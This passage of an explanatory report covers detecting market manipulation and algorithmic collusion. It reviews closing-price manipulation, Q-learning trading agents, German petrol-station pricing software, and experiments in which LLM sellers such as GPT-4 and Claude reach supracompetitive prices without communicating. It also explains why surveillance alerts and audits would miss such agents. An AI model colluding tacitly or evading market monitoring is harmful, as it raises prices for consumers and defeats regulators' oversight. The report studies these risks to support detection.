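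This works for conduct that is unusual in one account. If a thousand agents each stay below the threshold, the rule produces no alerts, however large their combined effect.

### The last minutes of trading

The closing price is worth manipulating because investment funds use it to value their holdings, and some contracts pay out according to it. A fund that owns a million shares at $10 can raise its reported value by $100,000 if it lifts the close by 1%. If the share is thinly traded, a modest purchase in the last few minutes of trading may be enough to do this.

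Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007), in *Measuring closing price manipulation*, studied cases that regulators had prosecuted. Returns, trading activity and the gap between buying and selling prices rose significantly at the end of a manipulated day, and prices fell back the next morning. The researchers combined these signs into an index of how likely and how intense the manipulation was.

Suppose a share's return in the last 15 minutes of trading has a standard deviation of 0.4%. On the last day of a quarter, the share rises 1.2% more than usual in those 15 minutes, while similar shares rise 0.2% more. The excess is 1.0%, or 2.5 standard deviations. If most of that excess disappears at the next opening, manipulation becomes more likely, because a price that rose on real news would normally stay up.

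Similar shares serve as the comparison because ordinary days are a poor baseline for the end of a quarter, when many funds have honest reasons to trade near the close. But Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) found in *Stock Price Manipulation* that a significant proportion of manipulation also takes place on the last day of a month or quarter. If several of the comparison shares are being pushed up too, subtracting their average hides part of the effect.

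A small push is much harder to detect. At the same noise level, if one trader raised the closing price by 0.01% every day, a test with the usual error rates would have an 80% chance of detecting it only after about 9,900 days, or 39 years of trading.

### Counting manipulation that nobody caught

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated. Putniņš's thesis, *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, puts the figure at 1.1% and estimates that about 300 instances go undetected or unprosecuted for every one that is prosecuted. It uses cases from American and Canadian exchanges.

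Regulators do not catch a random sample of manipulators, so nobody can get these figures by simply scaling up the prosecutions. The method, called detection-controlled estimation, starts from

P(prosecuted) = P(manipulated) × P(caught, given manipulation)

and fits a separate equation for each probability on the right. One describes which closing prices people are likely to manipulate, and the other describes which manipulations regulators are likely to catch.

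The data contain only the product of two probabilities, that manipulation occurs and that it is detected. If prosecutions cluster in thinly traded shares, manipulators may prefer those shares or regulators may find the evidence there easier to read. Separating the two probabilities requires assumptions about the form of the equations for each, and preferably some factor that affects detection but not manipulation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that a regulator's budget strongly affects both, presumably because manipulators are more careful when someone is watching.

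The two numbers in the thesis imply that prosecutions cover about one closing price in 27,000. The other 300 of every 301 cases are estimates from the model. If the true ratio of unprosecuted to prosecuted cases were 100 to 1, the share of manipulated closes would fall below 0.4%. I would treat the estimate as good evidence that prosecutions miss most manipulation, but weak evidence of exactly how much they miss.

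If roughly 1% of closes are manipulated, the false-alarm problem is less severe here than in the earlier search for ten steering agents among 10,000. On a day with 5,000 stocks, 50 closes would be manipulated. An alert with 80% power and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 40 of them along with about 50 honest ones. Nearly half of the alerts would be correct, which is manageable for a reviewer.

### A score for the whole market

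Regulators can also measure misconduct without naming a suspect. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, publishes a yearly market cleanliness statistic. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* defines it as the proportion of takeovers in which the share price moved abnormally before the announcement. A higher number means a less clean market. Buyers usually pay more than the market price, so anyone who knows about a takeover in advance can profit by buying shares.

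The baseline is an estimate of how the share would have moved given its past behaviour and the rest of the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this baseline. The statistic counts a takeover if the share's abnormal return over the two days before the announcement is positive and too large to attribute to ordinary variation. In November 2024 the FCA revised the method, adding a measure of intraday trading to make it more robust in volatile markets, as Mishcon de Reya's *How clean is the market, according to the FCA?* (2025) explains.

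The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* puts the statistic under the old method at 10% for 2018, 22% for 2020 and 8% for 2021. The new method gave 37.8% for 2024, but it produces systematically higher values, so the jump does not mean that insider trading quadrupled. MoneyAM reported that the statistic for 2025 was well above its five-year average of 33.7%. *Why Insider Trading Panic in UK Takeovers is a Complete Myth*, a commentary on the little-known website Everhem, gives the 2025 figure as 41%.

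Even if that is correct, a rise of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. London has only about 110 takeover announcements a year, so a proportion near 38% has a standard error of almost five points.

Many of the price rises also have a public explanation. Newspapers had already reported 42 of 110 deals before their official announcement, according to City AM's *FCA 'concerned' over number of takeovers leaked to press*. Leaking may break the rules, but someone who buys shares after reading the newspaper isn't an insider. Reverse causation is another problem. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* found that press speculation or share price movements had forced 40% of the 2024 announcements. In some of these cases the price rise caused the announcement, then counted as a warning sign because it came first.

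The FCA's measure of abnormal trading volume has a much larger sample. It rose from 5.6% of price-sensitive announcements in 2024 to 8.1% (154 of 1,898) in 2025. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the FCA says volatile markets may have caused it, so the baseline may have moved. The FCA describes all its measures as indirect in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (2024) and advises against reading any of them in isolation.

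For distributed steering, the greater limitation is that a cleanliness statistic needs a dated event. The FCA can look at the two days before each takeover became public because it knows the date, but there is no such date when a thousand agents shade prices every day.

### A market with two learning traders

Surveillance mostly looks for people who trade too much or at suspicious moments. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that profit by trading too little.

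In each round of their model, a new asset goes on sale and pays out its true value at the end. Two speculators know that value in advance, and each chooses how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. A third group ignores the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets the price, trying to avoid both a large inventory and a wrong price.

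Let d be the difference between the asset's true and usual values, and let each unit ordered move the price by λ. If the speculators order x and x′, the first one's expected profit is

x[d − λ(x + x′)]

A speculator who takes the other's order x′ as given does best by ordering x = (d/λ − x′)/2. When both do this, each orders d/(3λ) and earns d²/(9λ). If they acted as a cartel, each would order only d/(4λ) and earn d²/(8λ), which is 12.5% more. Smaller orders reveal less of what the speculators know, which gets them a better price.

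Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every order size in every situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each round, the program updates one entry:

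new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on the future, set at 0.95. The programs start by choosing at random and gradually shift to whichever order has the highest Q. They cannot communicate, and neither has instructions about the other.

The paper measures collusion as the share of the distance from competitive to cartel profits that the programs cover:

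Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit)

With very little noise and many investors who ignore news, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, close to the 9.4% that the formulas give (0.75 × 12.5%).

Dou and colleagues also found that prices were less accurate and the market was less liquid when there was more collusion. The formulas give a rough estimate of the loss of accuracy. The price moves two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value in competition and half of the way under a cartel. If both programs hold back equally and Δ = 0.75, each order is 12.5% smaller than in competition and the price moves 58% of the way, which leaves a pricing error a quarter larger than in competition.

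### Two routes to restraint

When there is little noise, the programs learn a form of punishment that economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each program trades cautiously as long as the last price was close to what it would have been if both had traded cautiously. If the price moved too far, both trade aggressively in the next round, which hurts their profits, and then return to trading cautiously.

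To show this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order once the programs had settled down. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade brought no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of roughly the same strength in the next round. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the arrangement depended on the price trigger.

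In a high-noise market, a program can infer little from the last price about what the other program did, so this mechanism fails. The programs hold back anyway because of a bias in how they learn. A large order sometimes coincides with random orders in the same direction, which move the price against it and cause a heavy loss. The program then gives that order size a low value and rarely tries it again, so the bad estimate stays. When a large order does unusually well by chance, the program repeats it and further experience corrects the estimate, so overall large orders end up undervalued. Each program earned about 54 units per round, roughly the same as in the low-noise market.

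Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". They accept that some economists would not count the second as collusion, since neither program reacts when the researchers force the other to trade more. The second route also complicates regulation, because limiting a program's memory may prevent price triggers but could worsen the learning bias.

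### Which alerts would fire

The usual surveillance alerts would probably not catch AI traders that learn to hold back. A spoofing alert depends on cancelled orders, and these programs never cancel. A closing-price alert depends on a burst of trading that pushes the price away from its true value, while these programs leave the price too close to where it started. An insider-trading alert might flag a trader who regularly anticipates price changes, but smaller orders make that less likely. The market cleanliness statistic could even improve, because prices would reflect less of the news before it became public.

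The punishment rounds give an auditor more evidence, since both programs suddenly trade more aggressively after an unusual price. The auditor could look for this pattern in order records, but honest traders also respond to unusual prices, often at the same moment.

An auditor could also test directly whether prices absorb too little of the news. In the noisy version of the model, an auditor who knew that competitive prices move 67% of the way to the asset's value would need only about 40 rounds to distinguish this from 58%. But the 67% figure assumes two speculators who know the value exactly and do not mind risk. Two competing traders whose shared forecast explained seven-eighths of the variation in value would also move the price 58% of the way on average, and honest traders who were slightly averse to risk might do the same. Risk aversion is an especially close match for the second route,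 because Dou and colleagues describe the learning bias as a kind of risk aversion.

An auditor with access to the programs could do better by repeating the shock experiment and watching for punishment. To test for the learning bias, the auditor could make a program place larger orders in a simulator and compare their average profit with the program's own estimate. Neither test is possible with order records alone.

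### Investors who chase trends

The follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), lets the programs plan and adds investors who buy because prices have been rising. It reports that when this trend-chasing is strong, the programs learn to create bubbles and profit from them, again without communicating.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how the programs buy together when the asset's true value rises, push the price above that value, and then sell to the investors who followed. This is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once a bubble is large, each program has an incentive to sell before the other, and if no large bubble forms, neither has much opportunity to punish the other for deviating. The programs overcame these problems with a more complicated set of price triggers.

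Existing surveillance has a better chance here, because driving a price up and selling to latecomers is an old form of manipulation. The US audit trail would show the same customers buying on the way up and selling near the top. But the rise starts with genuine good news, so a reviewer could reasonably read the buying as a response to the news and the selling as taking profits. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally wanted evidence of communication or intent before acting on collusion, and there would be no messages to find.

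### How far the simulations carry over

A table of values learned in a model market is very different from a deployed trading system. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) points out that studies in this literature usually use tabular Q-learning, partly because researchers can see what it has learned. It is also extremely slow. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, or between about three and 8,500 years at one round per second during US trading hours.

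Dou and colleagues answer that trading firms already train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This addresses the time that training takes, but each firm's simulator depends on that firm's guess about its rivals. Two programs that learned to hold back against simulated opponents might not do so when they trade against each other.

Goldstein argues that doubts about applying laboratory results to the field mostly concern human subjects, who may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, whereas a Q-learning program cannot detect that it is in one. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because the program will still learn something different if the real market differs from the model.

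Competition is another reason for caution, because the paper's main results use two speculators and collusion weakened as the number rose towards nine. The second route also does nothing to deter a better learner from taking advantage of a rival. By the formulas above, a trader facing a rival stuck at Δ = 0.75 could earn about 3% more by placing larger orders, and the rival would earn 15% less without ever retaliating. Trading firms spend heavily to find gains of that size. The price-trigger route is more robust because the rival would respond, but it needs a market with very little noise.

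The authors call the study a proof of concept. Nobody has tested it against real trading, because, as Goldstein says, researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms.

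## Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Pricing software has spread from airlines and hotels to online sellers and petrol stations, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) describe in *Algorithmic Collusion*. Sellers rarely say whether they use it, which makes its effect on real prices hard to study, as with trading algorithms. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used German petrol stations' prices to infer when each station had started using the software, then looked at how its margins changed. In markets with two stations, margins rose by about 38% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had.

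The data are unusually good because German stations have to report every price change to a government unit within a minute. Apps pass the prices on to drivers. The study covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Its main outcome is the margin, meaning the pump price minus value added tax (VAT) and the regional wholesale price. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre on a price of €1.36.

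### Guessing who had the software

According to the trade press, AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Assad and colleagues expected a station that adopted it to change its prices more often and by a different average amount, and to respond faster to rivals. They looked for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change, in each of these three markers.

The method tests every week in a long window as a possible break date by calculating how much better a model fits the data if it allows the station's behaviour to differ before and after that week. The week with the largest improvement is the best candidate. A station counted as an adopter if the best candidates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified.

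That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because every series has a most likely week for a break, even if no break happened. If the most likely weeks for three unrelated markers fell at random in a 100-week window, at least two would be within four weeks of each other at about 22% of stations. Requiring each break to be statistically significant would make such coincidences rarer. The timing is better evidence, because most of the breaks came in mid-2017, whereas chance would have spread them evenly.

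However, something else could have changed pricing that summer. The trade magazine that reported the software's arrival named the Danish company a2i Systems as the supplier, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active in Germany. Other companies sold similar products, and the study has no confirmed list of adopters to check its guesses against.

The final version of the paper drops the size of price changes as a marker and adds how strongly a station responds to crude oil prices and to local weather, as two of its authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The share of adopters fell to about 20%, and the estimated average effect on margins rose from 9% to about 15%.

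### One adopter or two

Stations choose whether to adopt pricing software, and a well-managed station might both adopt it and earn higher margins. The study therefore uses the share of other stations in the same brand that have adopted as an instrument, a variable that should affect a station's margin only through that station's own adoption. Head offices often subsidise and support new technology, and they are unlikely to time this to suit conditions at one station.

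For markets with two stations, the regression is

average margin = market effect + month effect + β₁ × (one has adopted) + β₂ × (both have adopted) + error

As in the Libor regression, the market and month effects remove permanent differences between markets and changes common to all markets. The instruments combine the two brands' adoption shares. If 60% of one brand's stations and 50% of the other's have adopted pricing algorithms, the instrument for "both" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the instrument for "one" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

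A market here is a five-digit postcode. The data contain 2,094 postcodes with a single station and 1,307 with two.

| Group in the 2021 version | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 cents a litre (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no rival in the postcode | No significant change |
| Adopters with at least one rival | +0.9 cents |
| Two-station markets, one adopter | No change |
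| Two-station markets, both adopters | +3.2 cents (about 38%) |

Average pump prices rose by 0.6 cents, or 0.5 cents excluding VAT, so about 0.3 cents of the 0.8-cent rise in margins must come from regional wholesale prices that moved in the adopters' favour. The software could not have caused that part. The two figures are much closer in two-station markets, where pump prices rose by 4 cents, or 3.4 cents excluding VAT, and margins rose by 3.2 cents.

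Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then, when one station cut its price, the other was more likely than before to cut its own immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues suggest that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable if the rival always follows.

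The published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to markets with three stations, where margins again rose only if every station had adopted algorithmic pricing.

### Why the contrast matters

The study found no significant rise in margins at adopting stations with no rival in their postcode. If margins at other adopters rose because the software predicted demand better, or because local demand was growing, they should have risen at these stations too. The comparison is imperfect because a postcode isn't a real market, and some of these stations have a competitor just across the boundary.

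The contrast between markets with one adopter and markets with two is more convincing. The study found no change in the average margin in markets with one adopter. If each adopter had simply raised its own margin by 3.2 cents, whatever its rival did, the average would have risen by 3.2 cents in markets with two adopters and by 1.6 cents in markets with one. Margins would also have risen in single-adopter markets if head offices had decided to charge more at the same time as they adopted the software.

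An alternative explanation would need to apply only where both stations changed their behaviour, as a local shock might. If a competitor just outside the postcode closed, both remaining stations might reprice more often and charge more, and the break test would label both as adopters. The instrument partly guards against this, because a local closure shouldn't affect what the two brands' stations do in other towns. A closure would probably also raise margins at once rather than a year later.

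A more awkward possibility is that some of the second adopters had no software. A human manager facing an algorithmic rival may start changing prices more often and responding faster, which are two of the markers of adoption. Some markets with only one algorithm would then be labelled "both" because the rival reacted strongly, leaving the "one" group with markets where the rival hardly reacted. Assad and colleagues reply that many markets have only one apparent adopter, so a station that reacts to an algorithm is not always classified as an adopter. This only partly resolves the problem, because managers differ in how much they react.

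Errors of a few weeks in dating adoption matter little when margins take a year to move. Errors about which stations adopted matter more, and using an instrument can make them worse. The instrumental-variable estimate takes the difference in margins between brands with many adopters and brands with few, and divides it by the difference in measured adoption. If the break test wrongly flags 10% of non-adopters and misses 20% of adopters, regardless of brand, the measured difference in adoption will be 70% of the true one. A true effect of 0.56 cents would then be estimated as 0.8 cents.

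The delay also fits poorly with the size of the effect. A pair of stations that adopted in mid-2017 has about 18 months of later data. If margins did not move for the first 12 months, an average rise of 3.2 cents would require a rise of about 9.6 cents in the last six, which is more than the whole average margin. This is a reason to trust the difference between pairs with one adopter and pairs with two more than the exact 38% figure. It isn't a contradiction, because pairs that adopted earlier have longer records and an instrumental-variable estimate is not a simple before-and-after average.

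### The smallest effect within reach

The 0.9-cent rise among adopters with a rival was statistically significant. If the significance level was the usual 5%, the standard error was at most about 0.46 cents. A two-sided test has 80% power to detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors, so the station-level comparison could reliably detect a rise of 1.3 cents, about 1% of the pump price, and perhaps a smaller one.

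The 0.1% nudge from the opening example would be 0.14 cents a litre. If the standard error was at that upper limit, detecting such a nudge would take about 90 times as much independent data. Adding stations might not provide it, because the instrument varies by brand and the 19 largest brands account for 71% of the stations, so the number of independent observations of adoption is far smaller than the 16,000 stations.

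Even with enough data, the choice of method would affect the estimate more than a nudge this small would. The estimated average effect rose from 9% to 15% of margins between versions of the study, a difference of about half a cent, nearly four times the size of the nudge.

Repeating the study today would be harder because of a new pricing rule. In March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the German economics ministry proposed letting stations raise prices only once a day but cut them as often as they liked (Siemroth, 2026). The rule took effect on 1 April, with the increase at noon. It replaced seven or eight daily price spikes with one, which would put a structural break in the first marker at almost every station. *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), a study of about 15,000 stations by the Düsseldorf competition institute DICE and the research centre ZEW, found that petrol margins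 rose by about 6 cents a litre between the two weeks before the rule and the two weeks after. That is nearly twice the effect of two stations adopting software. War-related price swings may account for part of the rise, and they are hard to separate from the rule's effect because every station came under it on the same day, leaving no German comparison group.

### What simulated sellers learn

Simulations can show whether algorithms can keep prices high by themselves, because the researcher knows the competitive price and sees every move. The best-known demonstration with learning algorithms that set prices, though not the earliest, is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They simulated a market with two sellers run by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method also used in the trading simulations. A seller with a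 lower price attracted more customers, but not all of them. Prices settled above the competitive level. When one program undercut the other, its rival punished it with lower prices, and then both returned to the high price.

The German results resemble this in two ways. The stations responded quickly to price cuts, and margins rose only after a long delay, as they might if software had to learn. But nobody knows whether the stations used Q-learning. Assad and colleagues interpret a2i's published description of its algorithm as closer to passive learning, in which a program predicts outcomes from past data without deliberately experimenting. In theory, such programs cannot reach a collusive outcome if each chooses its best immediate response.

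*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews later simulations that found much less collusion. High prices disappeared when Q-learning programs experimented enough, and collusion broke down when researchers moved programs to a market they had not trained in. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) paired several types of algorithm and found prices above the competitive level only when both sellers used UCB, an algorithm that favours options that might turn out to be good. The other pairs priced close to the competitive level. If these results hold in real markets, high prices depend on which programs compete, and an auditor who knows only that two sellers use algorithms can predict very little about their prices.

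### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, were the first to show this with language models. They ran two copies of GPT-4 as competing sellers in the same kind of market, with a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit. The copies could not communicate and were not told to coordinate, but they soon reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose above that level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found the same sensitivity in DeepSeek-V3.1. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, prices averaged 0.57 with one prompt and −0.17 with another.

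Real competitors may well buy software built on different models. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* with four sellers and the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The sellers saw everyone's recent prices but only their own sales and profits. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

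| Models running the four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit captured | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

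Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Sellers captured 0.31 of the extra monopoly profit across all mixed markets, compared with 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee reports that the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average, but that result is not significant after the paper's own correction for testing seven mixtures.

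The GPT markets had the highest average price, but their sellers made less profit than they would have in competition because prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. An auditor who looked only at prices would rank these markets as the most collusive in the experiment, although the GPT sellers' notes almost never mention cooperation and include no profit calculations.

Shared opening prices explain part of the pattern. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell and usually settled within about 30 rounds, but in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the sellers stayed at 3.00, even though each earned less than half the competitive profit. Copies of one model can therefore produce a large shared shift in price level just by starting from the same number.

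These sellers also sustained high prices differently from those Calvano and colleagues studied. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude seller, that seller cut its own price only about one time in five, which left room for others to profit. In mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to keep the price up and earned less than the models that priced just below it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports a similar arrangement, in which one agent holds a high price while another profits by charging less. An investigator who assumed that the seller who gained the most had led the price increase would therefore identify the wrong seller.

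### High prices without an agreement

The German study is good evidence of a level shift in prices that depended on both sellers changing how they priced. It doesn't show whether the programs learned to coordinate, because other mechanisms also raise prices.

Commitment is one way pricing algorithms can raise margins. In the theoretical model of *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), two sellers each choose a pricing program and cannot change it for a while. Because each program responds predictably to the other's prices, at least one seller always earns close to monopoly profit, and neither program has to learn anything. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025), Byrne, de Roos and colleagues found a real case of commitment among petrol retailers. Margins rose after an antitrust settlement cut off one company's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. The researchers attribute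 the rise to the company's own prices becoming more predictable without that data.

Short-sighted learning can produce high prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two sellers who each estimate demand from past data and maximise only immediate profit, with no way to communicate, punish or plan. Their prices repeatedly rise together to collusive levels and then fall back.

The stations' quick responses to price cuts don't settle the matter either. In 2015 Shell publicly promised its loyalty-card holders that each of its German stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Assad and colleagues cite research that this quickly raised average petrol prices, presumably because rivals had less to gain from undercutting Shell. Their own results hold when Shell stations are excluded, but one company's announcement had the same effect that they attribute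 to the algorithms.

Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. This would replace guesswork about which stations adopted the software and when, and show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier could be coordinating its customers' prices, deliberately or not. If they used different products, the rise in margins would have to come from how the separate programs respond to each other.

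## A proposed audit that tests one seller's records for collusion

A census of petrol-pricing software would show which program each station uses, but not whether the program charges what an independent competitor would. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing this from one seller's own records. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more by charging a different price, given what its rivals were charging at the time. The auditor doesn't need the program's code or an estimate of the competitive price.

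The audit is based on the idea that members of a cartel give up short-term profit. If two hotels agree to charge $120, either could win customers from the other by charging $100. A hotel that competes independently has no reason to pass up that profit.

### Regret with two prices

Economists call this kind of forgone profit regret. Hartline and colleagues use a version called calibrated regret, which is the most extra profit per round that the seller could have made by replacing each price it used with another. The replacement for $120 can differ from the replacement for $100, but every night priced at $120 must get the same replacement.

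Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms, and each occupied room costs it $40 a night. Over 100 nights, it charges $120 a room on the 60 busy nights and $100 on the 40 quiet nights.

| Price charged | Nights | Profit per night | Profit per night at the other price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 60 | 50 rooms × $80 = $4,000 | 70 rooms × $60 = $4,200 |
| $100 | 40 | 60 rooms × $60 = $3,600 | 40 rooms × $80 = $3,200 |

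Charging $100 instead of $120 would have earned $200 more on each busy night. Charging $120 instead of $100 would have lost $400 on each quiet night, so the best rule leaves those nights alone. The calibrated regret is therefore 60 × $200/100 = $120 a night, or about 3% of the hotel's profit. In symbols,

regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

where σ is the replacement rule, T the number of rounds, c the cost, pₜ the price in round t, and xₜ(p) what the seller would have sold in that round at price p.

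A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which that test misses collusion. Two sellers agree to charge 0.66 for products that buyers value at anything from 0 to 1. One of the sellers can recognise buyers who value neither product above 0.5, and charges them 0.30 instead. In the paper's demand model, this seller makes about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would have made 0.177, so the seller passes the simpler test. But lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price would have added about 0.013 per buyer, and calibrated regret detects this missed profit.

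The simpler test can fail even when no seller has special information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller leads a rival's learning program into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers pass the test even though they earn more than they would in competition.

### Why low regret counts as competing

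Hartline and colleagues (2024) treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, because some learning algorithms reduce calibrated regret toward zero in any market. The standard also allows prices to move together for honest reasons, as when hotels in a business district all charge more during the week.

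If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. In that equilibrium, no seller could gain by changing its price, even using what that price reveals about the other sellers.

The high prices reached by Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers do not meet this standard. The sellers avoided undercutting because it would bring punishment later, but regret compares profits within a single round, with rivals' prices held fixed. The audit would therefore fail sellers for tacit collusion, in which they keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions, without making an agreement. American courts have generally allowed this, partly because judges could not see how to order a company to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues answer that requiring suitable algorithms is reasonable because they are easy to obtain.

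That shows the rule is feasible, but it may be unfair to some sellers. A petrol station whose neighbour matches every price cut within minutes gains almost nothing by undercutting. If the audit's rounds are shorter than the neighbour's reaction time, the station will appear to have passed up a profit.

### What the records leave out

The hotel sold 50 rooms at $120, but its records can't show whether it would have sold 70 at $100. To find out, the hotel must sometimes charge $100 on a busy night. In the 2024 version of the audit, the seller's program assigns a probability to every price, draws one price at random using those probabilities, and logs the probabilities, the price and the sales. The auditor then divides the sales by the probability of the price drawn and enters zero for every other price.

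For example, if the hotel charges $100 on a tenth of busy nights and sells 70 rooms each time, each of those nights counts as 700 and the other busy nights count as zero, so the average is 70. The estimate is right on average but very noisy for prices the seller rarely tries.

Some sellers have harmless reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring $2.99 to $3.00. Hartline and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the requirement to try every price and had the auditor assume the worst about the missing ones. Since customers don't buy more when the price rises, the seller could have sold at most as much at an untried price as at the nearest lower price it did try. The auditor assumes it would have sold exactly that much, and calls the result pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the records.

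For a shop that skips $3.00, this assumption makes almost no difference. But if our hotel tried $100 and $120 on busy nights but never $110, the auditor would assume that it could have sold 70 rooms at $110 and made $4,900. The hotel would appear to have lost $900 on every night it charged $120. A seller that wants to pass therefore has to try prices like $110 itself to show how much it sells at them.

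The audit is much more lenient about costs. The regulator may not know what a room costs the hotel, so it sets a range of possible costs, calculates the regret at each one, and uses the lowest, called the plausible regret. At a cost of c dollars a room, replacing $120 with $100 gains the hotel 1,000 − 20c dollars on a busy night, which is zero when c is $50. Between $50 and $60, neither replacement gains anything. So if the regulator accepts that a room might cost $50, the hotel's regret falls from $120 a night to zero. The refined audit uses the lowest pessimistic regret over all the costs in the range.

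### How many rounds the audit needs

The main theorem in the 2025 paper gives a number of rounds that is always enough:

T ≥ 2(kp̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)² × log(2k²/α)

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price, r the regret that the regulator tolerates, π the lowest probability with which the seller draws any price it uses, and α the permitted error rate. After that many rounds, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every cost in the range fails with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem gives no guarantee for sellers that meet neither condition.

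Halving the regret to be detected quadruples the data required, as in the sample-size formula for nudges. The requirement also grows steeply with the number of possible prices, k, because k appears in the formula and a seller with many prices must draw each of them less often. If the seller draws all its prices equally often, going from two prices to ten multiplies the requirement by more than 300.

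The hotel's regret is $1.20 per room. Suppose the audit tolerates regret of $0.60, and the hotel chooses between two prices, drawing each at least 10% of the time. To distinguish the two levels of regret with a 5% error rate, the theorem requires about 200 million nights of records. Even an online shop that drew a new price every second would need more than six years.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the number is large, and suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent sales. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so an audit of a well-behaved market might need far less data. They leave finding a smaller bound as an open problem.

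The audit is also poorly suited to small nudges, because a small change in price barely affects profit near the most profitable price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the share of profit lost is the square of the ratio of the price error to the profit margin. If a seller's margin is 20% of its price, a 0.1% nudge is 0.5% of the margin and reduces profit by 0.0025%. Halving the nudge cuts the regret to a quarter, so the audit needs sixteen times as much data, while an ordinary test of the price level needs four times as much.

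### Honest failures and collusive passes

A seller can fail the audit because its program sets prices badly, as the GPT sellers that overpriced in Lee's simulated markets probably would have. Hartline and colleagues (2025) accept that an honest seller can fail this way but don't consider it a serious problem, because good algorithms are available and a company that wants profits has no business reason to use a bad one.

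This is a reasonable defence of a rule requiring competent pricing software. It would not justify punishing a seller for collusion, because a failed audit shows only that the seller's prices were not the most profitable in the short run.

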